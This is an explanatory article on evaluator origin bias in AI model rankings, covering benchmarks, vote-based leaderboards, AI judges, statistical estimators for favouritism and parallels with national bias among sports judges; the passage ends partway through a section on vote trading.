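# Evaluator origin bias: when a country's benchmark ranks its own AI models

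## How AI models are ranked and who does the ranking

Evaluators rank AI models by their test results, and two evaluators can place the same model quite far apart. In spring 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model, V4 Pro. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. By CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's own figures, the gap was about two months. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, gives a longer lag in reasoning, roughly 3 to 6 months.

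An evaluator is a person, institution or AI model that writes, runs, grades or publishes a test of AI models. Every evaluator has an origin, meaning a country, a developer or both. Origin bias occurs when an evaluator gives a model of its own origin extra credit for work of the same quality. A six-month gap between a Chinese company's figures and a US agency's could reflect origin bias, but it could also result from different test questions alone. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how a ranking is made and which choices are left to the evaluator.

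### Benchmarks and three ways to grade them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA-Diamond, one of the best known, has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems in which a model must resolve realistic bug reports.

A short program grades tests like these by finding the answer letter in the model's reply and comparing it with a key, or by running the model's code against a set of tests. The same reply gets the same mark whoever made the model, but someone has to decide how strict the program should be. Epoch AI, a non-profit that runs benchmarks and publishes the results, gives no points on GPQA-Diamond for an answer in the wrong format. Under that rule, three older models, one Chinese and two French, scored between 13% and 15%, below the 25% expected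 from blind guessing.

A letter of complaint or a piece of advice has no answer key, so some evaluators ask people to judge it. On Arena, an American public voting site, a visitor types a request, reads two answers and picks one. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, according to Contrary Research, an investment research outlet. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a collection of such votes, a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

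Human graders are slow and expensive, so many evaluators now use an AI judge, a language model that grades or compares the answers of other models (often called "LLM-as-a-judge" in the literature). The judge receives the question, the answer and usually a rubric, which lists what an answer must contain to earn each mark. Epoch AI notes that some benchmarks use a second language model to grade the answers or to play the part of a user, and that the choice of this model can have a sizable effect on the score. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, advises evaluators to check an AI judge against human judgements on a representative sample and to consider using several judges.

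### From answers to a ranking

A model's score is usually a plain average. If it answers 150 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, it scores 75.8%. That number can describe how well the model does on these particular questions, or how well it would do on the much larger population of questions like them. NIST's *New Report*, from the US standards agency that houses CAISI, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy, and warns that evaluators often fail to make clear which they mean. The difference matters for ranks because, as an estimate of generalized accuracy, 75.8% on 198 questions has a standard error of about three percentage points. A rival with 156 correct answers is ahead on the benchmark but may well not be ahead on science questions in general.

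Rankings based on votes need another method because no visitor compares every model with every other. The Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model a strength s and assumes that A beats B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). If A wins two-thirds of the votes against B, and B wins two-thirds against C, then strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results. These strengths imply that A would win four-fifths of the votes against C, even if no voter compared the two.

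Arena uses a variant of this model and reports the strengths as chess-style ratings, in which a 400-point lead conventionally means odds of ten to one. On 22 November 2026, after 9,241,799 votes on 427 models, Arena (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. A seven-point lead on this scale means an expected win rate of 51%. Even the tenth-place model, with 1,501 points, should win about 46% of its votes against the leader. The order at the top of such a list therefore depends on very slight preferences, and a small lean among the voters would be enough to change it.

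Item response theory comes from psychological testing, where it estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. CAISI uses its simplest form. Each AI model has a capability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the model succeeds with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model with capability θ = 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, because σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and a 27% chance for a question of difficulty 2. Software then estimates the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the right and wrong answers. The method is mathematically close to Bradley-Terry, with questions in place of opponents. A practical advantage is that the models need not all answer the same questions. For example, CAISI had V4 Pro's results on only part of one cybersecurity benchmark and estimated the rest.

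CAISI sets its capability scale so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task where V4 Pro has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. To express the lag in months, CAISI finds an American model of similar capability, in this case GPT-5, and counts back to its release.

### The five choices of an evaluator

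To produce any of these scores, an evaluator chooses which questions to ask, which models and versions to test, which settings and tools to allow, who grades the answers, and how to weight and publish the results. Each choice can decide which model comes first. In an invented test, two models, Alder and Birch, answer 50 mathematics questions and 50 programming questions. Alder gets 40 and 30 right and Birch gets 33 and 35, so Alder wins by 70 to 68. Each row below the starting version changes only one thing.

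| Choice | What the evaluator does | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 50 mathematics questions, 50 programming questions | 70 | 68 |
| Questions | Asks 25 in mathematics and 75 in programming, with the same success rates | 65 | 69 |
| Models and versions | Tests Alder's smaller, cheaper version | 64 | 68 |
| Settings and tools | Lets both models run their code before they answer | 72 | 74 |
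| Grader | Has a different AI judge mark the programming answers that need a written explanation | 70 | 71 |
| Weighting and publication | Counts programming double in the published average | 66.7 | 68.7 |

An honest evaluator could defend any of the choices in these rows. An answer key removes discretion over grading but not over the other four choices, so a ranking based entirely on objective marks can still be biased.

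The choice of questions can change the measured gap between models. Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead on Arena shrinks to one point when Arena counts only votes on software and IT requests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, from June 2026, matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall capability and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cybersecurity. It therefore lagged by about six months overall and about four in cybersecurity. Public questions may also appear in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination, which raises its score above what it would get on unseen questions. A held-out test, whose questions stay private, reduces that risk, but outsiders then have to trust the evaluator's description of it.

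A model's name rarely tells readers exactly what the evaluator tested. Arena lists most models with an effort level, such as "High" or "Max", which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. In November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was one point above Claude Fable 5.2, a much newer model from the same company, on Arena's list. Epoch AI prioritizes leading releases from the main laboratories, and also looks for the best models with downloadable weights and for models from outside the US.

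Settings and tools probably affect scores most. On simple multiple-choice tests, the wording of the instructions hardly matters any more. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the sampling temperature for one OpenAI model on GPQA-Diamond, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain on a test of 198 questions. On long tasks that involve tools, the scaffold, which is the software that operates the model and gives it its tools, matters more. On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

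The computers that run the model can matter as much. Anyone may host an open-weight model, whose files are free to download, and Epoch AI found that some hosting companies returned empty replies or cut answers short. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points on one benchmark between its own interface and the standard one. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are both open-weight, so such faults are more likely to lower their scores than those of a closed American model, even if the evaluator favours neither country. The international network's guide suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy.

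The weighting of benchmarks gets less attention than it should. CAISI's capability estimate gives equal weight to five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain, so a single test of abstract reasoning can count as much as three mathematics tests combined. Other weightings would also be reasonable. Evaluators also use judgment in deciding what to publish, such as whether to include error margins. With a standard error of four or five points on each score, Alder and Birch would share first place in every row of the table.

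### Who the evaluators are

Government institutes are the evaluators with the most obvious national origin. In the United States, CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" (SI) being the current administration's term for AI. Its task, according to its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to assess "U.S. and adversary SI systems" and work to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". This mandate gives CAISI a declared stake in how American AI fares, though it is not evidence about any particular score. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together with CAISI, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,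 Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the European Union, Japan and Kenya but not China. In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, a collection of benchmarks with its own rankings.

Developers test their own models at nearly every release and compare the results with those of rival models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 74.2% for DeepSeek's model on a software engineering benchmark, against 74.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 73.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek's lead over Opus 5 is only 0.2 points, and DeepSeek itself made the choices behind the comparison. OpenAI in the US and Mistral in France publish similar comparisons.

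Universities more often write the questions. Carnegie Mellon University developed the benchmark for the joint British and American test of Kimi K3. Princeton University researchers study how reliably AI agents perform, and they presented this work to the US agency in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). ETH Zurich developed MathArena, a set of mathematics competitions for AI models. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua universities produced C-Eval, a benchmark of Chinese exam questions, in 2023.

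Private testers include the American group Epoch AI; SuperCLUE, which ranks models on Chinese-language tasks; and the French company Giskard, which tests models for safety faults. Arena also has public counterparts in China and France. The Shanghai laboratory set up CompassArena, and the French government runs a voting site that had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, according to *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026).

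These categories can overlap within a single ranking. When CAISI tested V4 Pro, it wrote its own held-out programming test, took abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation and drew cybersecurity tasks from a platform at Arizona State University. Its science questions included a benchmark from OpenAI, whose models were among those V4 Pro was compared with. DeepSeek measured V4.1-Flash on Zurich's mathematics problems. The questions, settings and grading in a ranking can therefore come from evaluators in different places.

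## What evaluator origin bias is and how it can be measured

Origin bias is the extra credit an evaluator gives to a model from its own country for work of the same quality. Suppose an American and a Chinese grader read the same essay by a Chinese model, and the American gives it 80 while the Chinese grader gives it 85. The five extra points could be origin bias, but the Chinese grader may be more generous to everyone. To check, we can compare the two graders' scores on essays by models from other countries. If the Chinese grader is five points higher there too, there is no origin bias. If the difference there is only two points, origin bias is one possible explanation for the other three.

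Because the definition concerns relative credit, it also covers an evaluator who marks down competing models. *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025), a review of research on gymnastics, figure skating and similar sports, distinguishes judges who help compatriots by inflating their scores from judges who help them by deflating their rivals' scores. When an evaluator scores only two models, nobody can tell from the scores which of these happened, because adding four points to one model changes the gap as much as taking four from the other.

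### Five things that look like origin bias

An American evaluator may rank American models first because they are better. The University of Hong Kong's *Evaluation of Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities in Chinese-Language Contexts* covered 37 American and Chinese models released up to September 2025. For the part on Olympiad problems, Jiang, Lu and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Olympiad Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 48, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 44 and the best Chinese models 28. These evaluators worked in Hong Kong and Xi'an, so favouritism towards American models is unlikely to explain the gap.

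AI judges differ so much in strictness that the difference can easily be mistaken for bias. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges grade the same 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave 30 points more than the human graders, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 189 points fewer. Yet the two judges' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.50 and 0.53). Students wrote these essays, so the 219-point gap between the judges wasn't favouritism towards any AI model. If Llama had written them, the same gap would have looked like strong favouritism.

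Relevance is the degree to which a test measures what its intended users need, and it can favour home models without any bias. *Evaluating the Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 Versus OpenAI Models* reports that DeepSeek-R1 answered 96% of the questions on China's national medical licensing examination correctly. Two other Chinese models scored 95% and 93%, while three OpenAI models scored about 75%. This result is much more relevant to a hospital in Wuhan than to one in Ohio. People disagree about how far an evaluator may go in choosing such tests.

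Contamination could also explain part of that gap, if the exam questions were in the Chinese models' training data, but contamination is hard to detect from scores alone. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74% of the public SWE-bench Verified problems, five points behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, CAISI's held-out programming test, it scored 44%, 16 points behind Opus. Contamination would produce this pattern, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini fell slightly further, from 73% to 41%. PortBench may be better at separating the strongest models from the rest. Contamination also doesn't always raise scores. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found that most models did better on the contaminated parts of two benchmarks but showed no consistent gain on a third.

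The last of the five is random error. CAISI put the Chinese model V4 Pro at 800 ± 28 on its capability scale and the American model GPT-5.4 mini at 749 ± 46, with 95% confidence intervals. If the two errors are independent, V4 Pro leads by 51 ± 54 points, so an equally careful evaluator could find GPT-5.4 mini ahead.

A judge's uncertainty can also look like self-preference. A model that gets a question wrong is probably also a poor judge of other answers to it, and may choose its own wrong answer more or less by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asking the judge again. On a reading comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5% of being the better one, but it rated other models'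 wrong answers 7.6 points higher, so the first figure isn't evidence of self-preference. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, this kind of uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average.

### Strictness, quality and interaction

A simple model separates most of these effects. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, write the average credit that judge j gives to candidate c as

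P(j,c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

Here μ is the overall average, a_j is the judge's general generosity (negative for a strict judge), and b_c is the candidate's quality as the whole panel of judges sees it. The interaction γ_jc is the credit this judge gives this candidate beyond what the judge's generosity and the candidate's quality would predict. Origin bias appears as a positive γ where the judge and the candidate share an origin.

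Estimating these terms requires a crossed design, in which every judge scores every candidate. It also requires a convention for where zero lies, because adding five points to every a_j and subtracting five from μ would leave all the scores the same. The usual convention is that the a's sum to zero, as do the b's, and that the γ's sum to zero for each judge and for each candidate. All the terms are then relative to the panel, so if every judge overrates American models by the same amount, the excess is included in b_c and mistaken for quality.

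When all the judges use one test, relevance and contamination also raise or lower a model's b_c regardless of who the judge is, and they do not change γ.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) applies Rasch measurement to AI judges. This is a form of item response theory that also gives each judge its own severity. The model has no interaction term, so the distance between two candidates on its scale must be the same whoever judges them. Scores can be compared only if this invariance holds. Origin bias would be one reason for data not to fit the model. Rasch researchers treat such misfit as information about the judges or the test, and do not add terms to the model to account for it.

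A single positive γ is weak evidence of origin bias, because judges evidently disagree about individual pieces of work for many reasons. In Sunkavalli's experiment, no judge shared an origin with any of the students, yet interactions between particular judges and particular essays made up 14.3% of the variance in scores. Differences in overall strictness made up another 16.7%. Positive γ's across many same-origin pairs are much stronger evidence of origin bias.

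### Why one must hold the candidate fixed

The obvious way to look for bias is to compare a judge's score for its own side with its scores for everyone else. Awuni and colleagues show why this fails. Their panel has four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), and each family supplies one judge and one candidate. In a table with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate, the obvious comparison for family f runs along a row:

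Row_f = P(f,f) − ⅓ × (sum of P(f,c) over the other three candidates)

Now put the model into this formula. Both μ and a_f occur in every cell of the row, so they cancel. The four b's add up to zero, which means that the other three add up to −b_f and average −b_f/3. Subtracting that average from b_f gives b_f + b_f/3, or (4/3)b_f. The γ's in the row also add up to zero, so the same step turns them into (4/3)γ_ff. The result is

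Row_f = (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff)

The row-wise estimator therefore mixes the bias with the candidate's quality. It makes a fair judge from a strong family look biased, and it can hide the bias of a judge from a weak family.

The alternative is to hold the candidate fixed and compare the judges, which means going down a column:

Col_f = P(f,f) − ⅓ × (sum of P(j,f) over the other three judges)

This time μ and b_f are in every cell and cancel. The a's and γ's remain, and by the same arithmetic

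Col_f = (4/3)(a_f + γ_ff)

Each judge in this panel compares answers in pairs and gives one point per pair, either to the winner or split between the two answers. Every judge therefore gives the same total, so none can be more generous than another and the a's are all zero. The column-wise estimator then reduces to (4/3)γ_ff. The choice of estimator greatly affects the results. The row-wise estimates were 0.160 for Qwen and −0.004 for Yi, while the column-wise estimate was 0.076 for both.

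(With n judges and n candidates, the factor 4/3 becomes n/(n − 1).)

Ordinary scores from 0 to 100 have no fixed total, so a_f does not disappear. A lenient judge then looks biased in the column just as a strong candidate does in the row. One has to remove both:

γ_ff = P(f,f) − (average score that judge f gives) − (average score that candidate f gets) + (overall average)

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) criticizes two methods used in earlier research on AI judges. Some studies compared a judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for other models' answers, so their measure of bias included differences in quality. Others compared the judge's scores with human scores, so their measure included the judge's general leniency. The paper instead uses a regression that predicts a judge's score from a reference score, usually the average of three human raters,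 with separate terms for the judge's leniency, a bonus for its own answers and a bonus for other models in its family. In one simulation, the judge's score is 0.8 times the reference score, plus 0.25 if the answer is its own. If humans rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other model's answer 0.40.

The additive model has no term for the factor of 0.8. A judge may stretch or compress the scale as well as shift it. On one set of English essays, Sunkavalli found that all 11 judges tested were harsher towards better essays, and on another set the typical judge was harsher towards worse ones. If a judge that compresses the scale comes from the country with the strongest models, the compression shows up as a negative γ for those models, even though the judge's scoring doesn't depend on country.

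### A two-country example

An American evaluator might give an American model 80 points and a Chinese model 70, while a Chinese evaluator reading the same answers might give them 76 and 74. The American model would then lead by 10 points with the first evaluator and by 2 with the second.

Random error aside, the difference of 8 points measures how differently the two evaluators treat the two models. An evaluator's overall strictness doesn't affect it. If the Chinese evaluator took ten points off both models, the scores would be 66 and 64 and the lead would still be 2. The models' quality doesn't affect it either, because both evaluators judged the same work. But the difference could come from the American evaluator inflating the American model's score, the Chinese evaluator inflating the Chinese model's score, or both.

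If the true lead is L, the American evaluator's bias is 10 − L and the Chinese evaluator's bias is L − 2. The two biases add up to 8 whatever L is.

| True lead of the American model | American evaluator's bias towards the American model | Chinese evaluator's bias towards the Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −2 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |

A single evaluator's table cannot show origin bias, because a lead of 10 is equally compatible with a true lead of 10 and a true lead of 0. Tables from two evaluators show only the sum of their biases, and the interaction formula cannot separate the two. It gives γ = 2 for both same-country pairs, but the values are equal because of the convention that the γ's add up to zero, so they don't show that the bias is evenly split.

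A third evaluator, say from Brazil, can help show how much bias each of the first two has. If the Brazilian evaluator is neutral and finds an American lead of 6 points, the other two are each biased by 4 points. If it overstates the American lead by 3 points, the true lead is 3 and the biases are 7 and 1.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case with the same arithmetic. Qwen2.5-72B, from China's Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-70B, from America's Meta, answered 500 requests, and each model then judged the pairs of answers. Qwen preferred its own answers 52.3% of the time, and Llama preferred Qwen's 50.0% of the time. A panel of three other models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. By that standard, Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points and Llama overrated itself by 4.5. The two biases sum to 2.3 points (−2.2 + 4.5), which is the gap between Qwen's and Llama's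 figures. Without the panel, that gap might suggest that Qwen slightly favours itself.

This does not prove much about Qwen or Llama. Differences of two points on 500 requests could easily be chance. The panel consisted of models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and it agreed with human annotators on 74 of the 100 other pairs used to check it. Still, the case shows that the choice of reference can completely change which model appears biased.

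An evaluator from a third country is not necessarily neutral. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, found that figure skaters with a compatriot on the judging panel got higher scores from that judge and also from the other judges, possibly because judges traded votes. Using the other judges as a neutral baseline would therefore underestimate the skater's total advantage. Braeunig reports that there is some evidence of the opposite in ski jumping, with judges marking an athlete down to offset a colleague's expected favouritism, although later studies dispute it. Using judges who do this as the baseline would exaggerate the colleague's bias.

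Another weakness of using a single evaluator per country is that an individual preference can look like national bias. The American evaluator in the example might favor the American model only because it writes long answers and the evaluator prefers them. With ten evaluators and ten models from each country, one could check whether the pattern holds across the country or comes from just a few individuals. No pair of published rankings includes nearly that many of each.

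### When the evaluators use different tests

So far, both evaluators have judged the same answers. But in national rankings, each evaluator normally uses its own questions, so the two leads may differ even if both evaluators are perfectly fair.

Let L_A be the American model's true lead on the American test and L_C its true lead on the Chinese test. The observed leads are 10 and 2 as before, but now

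sum of the two biases = 8 − (L_A − L_C)

If the American model's true lead is 9 points on the American test and 3 points on the Chinese one, differences between the tests account for 6 of the 8 points and bias for only 2. If the true leads are 10 and 2, there is no bias. We cannot tell these cases apart from the two tables, because each evaluator used only one test and γ now includes everything that differs between the tests, such as relevance, contamination and difficulty.

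The choice of test can have a large effect on how models rank. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-driven orthodontic education practices*, a review of AI in orthodontics, describes a set of dental questions in English and Chinese. In English, GPT-4o came first with 74%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 60%. In Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 came first with 76%. If an American evaluator had published the English results and a Chinese evaluator the Chinese ones, each would have ranked its home model first, and readers might well have suspected both of favouritism.

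CAISI's disagreement with DeepSeek also comes mostly from the use of different benchmarks. The two-month lag is based on benchmarks that DeepSeek selected and reported, and the eight-month lag on benchmarks that CAISI selected. To check that it was running the model correctly, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, the only benchmark for which it reports such a check. There was no disagreement for bias to explain on that benchmark, but bias could still have affected which benchmarks CAISI selected. CAISI says that it committed to its selection in advance and did not choose benchmarks by their results. This rules out the crudest kind of favouritism, but the selection could still suit American models for other reasons.

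Evaluators can run the same benchmark under different conditions. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in instructions, software and the budget for each task. Settings that lower every model's score by the same number of points only make the test stricter, but settings that lower some scores more than others change the gaps between models, which can be mistaken for bias.

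The remedy is for each evaluator to run both tests, under agreed settings, and grade all the answers. The American evaluator's figure for the American model's lead on the Chinese test could then be compared directly with the Chinese evaluator's figure for the same answers. This comparison cannot show whether either test was a fair choice. An evaluator who claims to measure general ability but picks the tasks on which home models do best also favors those models. To call that origin bias, one needs to know what the test was supposed to measure and for whom, which the scores cannot show.

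### Why intent does not matter for the measurement

Some judges favour their own side on purpose. Braeunig's review describes national federations that choose the judges for international competitions and can withhold future assignments from those who do not help. The former figure skating champion Katarina Witt said that judges in state-controlled sport "were told to" and "had no choice."

Other judges may favor their compatriots without knowing it. Athletes and judges from one country often learn the same idea of what a good performance looks like, because the judges advise at home and attend the same training sessions. Familiarity alone can also raise scores, as it did in experiments where gymnastics judges saw a performance repeatedly, although Braeunig doubts that this matters much in real competitions. Similarly, an American grader who uses American chatbots every day could come to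 prefer their style.

The estimators use only the scores, not the judge's intent. A judge who adds four points under orders has the same γ as one who adds four points out of habit, and does the same damage to the ranking. The estimators can therefore be applied to AI judges without deciding whether a language model can intend anything. A positive γ is also not an accusation, because an honest institute that follows its published method exactly can still have one.

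Intent matters when deciding how to respond to the bias. The threat of suspension may deter a judge who cheats, but it will do little to change an honest judge's taste. Scoring patterns can hint at intent, because a judge who cheats gains most by helping compatriots who have a real chance of a medal. Of the 12 studies in Braeunig's review that looked for such strategic scoring, eight found at least some sign of it, though many of the studies compared averages without testing whether the differences could be due to chance.

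## Home bias among sports judges and credit rating agencies

In figure skating, gymnastics, diving and ski jumping, several judges from different countries score the same performance, a feature most AI rankings lack. Because the quality of the performance is the same for every judge, researchers can measure origin bias more cleanly in sport than almost anywhere else.

The International Skating Union (ISU), which governs figure skating, publishes each judge's marks. Its score sheet *Judges Details per Skater* (2026) covers the free dance by the Americans Madison Chock and Evan Bates in the Olympic team event in Milan. Five of the nine judges gave the first element a 5, the highest grade, and four gave it a 4. All nine saw the same skating, so it can't explain why they disagreed.

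### How researchers hold the performance fixed

Many studies fit some version of this equation to the scores:

score = performance + judge + β × (1 if the judge and the athlete share a country, otherwise 0)

Here β, the average extra credit judges give compatriots, is the interaction γ averaged over all judge-athlete pairs from the same country.

Braeunig (2025), in *Patriotic bias in sports judging*, fitted this equation to 22,698 skating scores and 2,466 snowboarding scores from the 2022 Winter Olympics. The snowboarding scores show why the performance term is necessary. Judges gave compatriots an average of 52.4 points out of 100 and other riders 50.2, mainly because the riders with a compatriot on the panel performed slightly better. When Braeunig compared each score with the other judges' scores for the same run, the bias was negligible. In skating, the bias remained after the same correction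 and was significantly larger than in snowboarding.

Braeunig lists evidence of the same bias in gymnastics (Heiniger and Mercier), diving at the 2000 Olympics (Emerson and colleagues), dressage, and Muay Thai. Skating and ski jumping have the most data.

### How much judges favour their compatriots

The best-known estimate of home bias in skating comes from *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (Zitzewitz, 2006). The skating data cover 2,976 performances at 16 events between 2000 and 2002, most of them scored by eight or nine judges. Judges ranked skaters from their own country 0.45 standard deviations higher than the other judges did. The standard deviation here measures how much judges usually differ over a single performance.

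The bias was small in points because judges usually agreed closely. The total mark ran up to 12 points, and the standard deviation among judges of one performance was 0.35, so the bias comes to about 0.16 points. Marks varied much more between skaters in the same round, with a standard deviation of 1.23. A bias of this size could easily decide between two skaters of similar quality, but it wouldn't carry a weak skater to a medal. Zitzewitz notes that 20 to 25 performances are enough to establish the bias with statistical confidence.

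In ski jumping, instruments measure the distance and five judges score the style. *Nationalistic bias among international experts* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2022) examined every World Cup, World Championship and Olympic competition from the 2010/11 season to 2016/17. The data included 76,775 scores from 203 competitions, according to Science Norway's *Ski jumping judges favour contestants from their own nations*. Judges again scored their compatriots significantly higher, but the size of the bias varied widely by country. Russian judges gave compatriots 0.22 points more than the other judges gave for a similar jump, which is about 0.7 of the usual standard deviation within a panel (0.3 points). For comparison, the Norwegian jumper Halvor Egner Granerud missed a world title in 2020 by 0.5 points. Norwegian and Finnish judges showed no favouritism.

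The bias was larger among judges from countries that score worse on the Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks countries by how corrupt their public sectors appear to be. Science Norway cautions that this doesn't mean the judges were corrupt, and suggests that countries differ in how far people accept bending rules for their own side. The correlation covers about a dozen countries, which differ in many other ways. The rules of the competition matter too. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026), a later study of 29,383 scores, found clear favouritism in panels that counted every judge's score, including extreme ones.

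Skating has changed its scoring system since Zitzewitz's first study, and for more than a decade the ISU hid which judge gave which mark. When it began naming judges again in 2016, reporters could repeat the test. BuzzFeed News' *Top-Level Figure Skating Judges Consistently Favor Skaters From Their Home Countries* compared each judge's score with the average of the other judges on the panel. Across more than 1,600 performances, judges gave skaters from their own country an average advantage of 3.4 points. Chinese judges gave the largest boost of any country with enough data, 4.6 points. Of more than 200 judges, 27 favoured compatriots so consistently that chance would produce that pattern less than once in 100,000 times.

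Most final scores fell between the 40s and a little over 220. A full panel has nine judges, so 3.4 extra points from one of them raise a plain average by less than 0.4. A difference that small can still change a skater's placement. At a competition in 2016, the Russian skater Sergei Voronov finished fourth, 0.20 points ahead of China's Boyang Jin. When BuzzFeed News replaced the Russian judge's marks with the average of the other judges' marks, Voronov dropped to fifth. BuzzFeed News' follow-up, *How Figure Skating Judges May Have Shaped The Olympic Podium* (2018), found at least two cases at the 2018 Olympics where national preference may have affected the final standings.

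The ISU's own check for biased scoring missed nearly all of this. Its software assessed each performance separately and flagged only scores far from the panel's average. When BuzzFeed News rebuilt the software from public documents, the rebuilt version flagged barely 1% of the marks for technical elements. A judge who adds a few points every time doesn't stand out in any single performance, so the bias shows up only when someone adds up a season's scores.

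The most recent figures come from the 2026 Winter Olympics, where Akabas, of the sports business outlet Sportico, compared the marks skaters got from their own country's judge with those from the rest of the panel. In the short programmes, 30 of 36 judges favoured their compatriots, and the average advantage was 1.93 points. In the longer programmes, it was 3.34 points. According to Sauertieg's *Data Shows Clear Bias In Figure Skating Scoring At Winter Olympics*, the analysis also allowed for how each judge scored in general. Judges scored skaters from their own country in 100 routines, giving the highest mark on the panel in 27 of them and the lowest in only two.

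Public anger had centred on a French judge in the ice dance event, which a French couple won ahead of Chock and Bates. The ISU replied that a range of scores is normal in any panel. But with nine judges and no favouritism, the home judge should give the best score in about 11 routines out of 100 and the worst in about 11. Normal variation can't explain why home judges gave the best score in 27 and the worst in only 2.

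### Liking, taste and career pressure

Some judges want their own side to win. A former member of a committee that monitors judges told BuzzFeed News, "When I was a judge, I used to place my skaters one place higher." The bias can also be much smaller. Braeunig describes an older skating study, by Campbell and Galbraith, that found a bias of about half a step on the scoring scale. One would expect this if judges who hesitate between two neighbouring marks always gave compatriots the higher one. Heiniger and Mercier's work on gymnastics is one of the few studies to suggest that judges favour compatriots knowingly.

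Shared training and taste would lead judges to give compatriots the same high scores even if they had no wish to help them. The marks of East and West German skating judges correlated during the Cold War although their governments were opponents, which is one piece of evidence for this explanation. Scholten, Schneemann and Deutscher's *The Impact of Age on Nationality Bias and Cultural Proximity Bias* found that ski jumping judges also favour jumpers from culturally similar countries, and that younger judges favour compatriots less. Braeunig attributes the younger judges' smaller bias to a more international sporting world, and offers the same explanation for snowboarding, where riders and judges from many countries train and travel together from early on. Skaters and skating judges, by contrast, start in local clubs and rise through national associations.

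The snowboarding comparison is suggestive, but it is based on only eight judges. Skating judges depend on their national federations for appointments, so the difference between the sports could come from career pressure as easily as from taste.

*How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) gives better evidence on how career incentives affect bias. National federations choose the judges in skating, while the international federation chooses them in ski jumping. Ski jumping judges are less biased at minor competitions than at major ones, apparently because they don't want to hurt their chances of judging at the Olympics. Skating judges are more biased at minor competitions, where their federation can see whether they are loyal. Taste alone should produce about the same bias at both kinds of event. Zitzewitz suspects that some skating judges are more biased than they would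 like to be.

Taste also doesn't easily explain the bias in technical marks. Where a judge grew up shouldn't much affect whether they think a skater took off from the correct edge of the blade. Yet Zitzewitz found that the bias was nearly as large for the execution of jumps and spins as for artistic qualities such as choreography, where national styles could matter.

### Vote trading and the behaviour of the other judges

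At the 2002 Olympics, a Russian pair won gold although most observers thought a Canadian pair had skated better. The French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, said the French federation had pressured her to vote for the Russians in return for a vote for a French couple in ice dancing. She later took this back.

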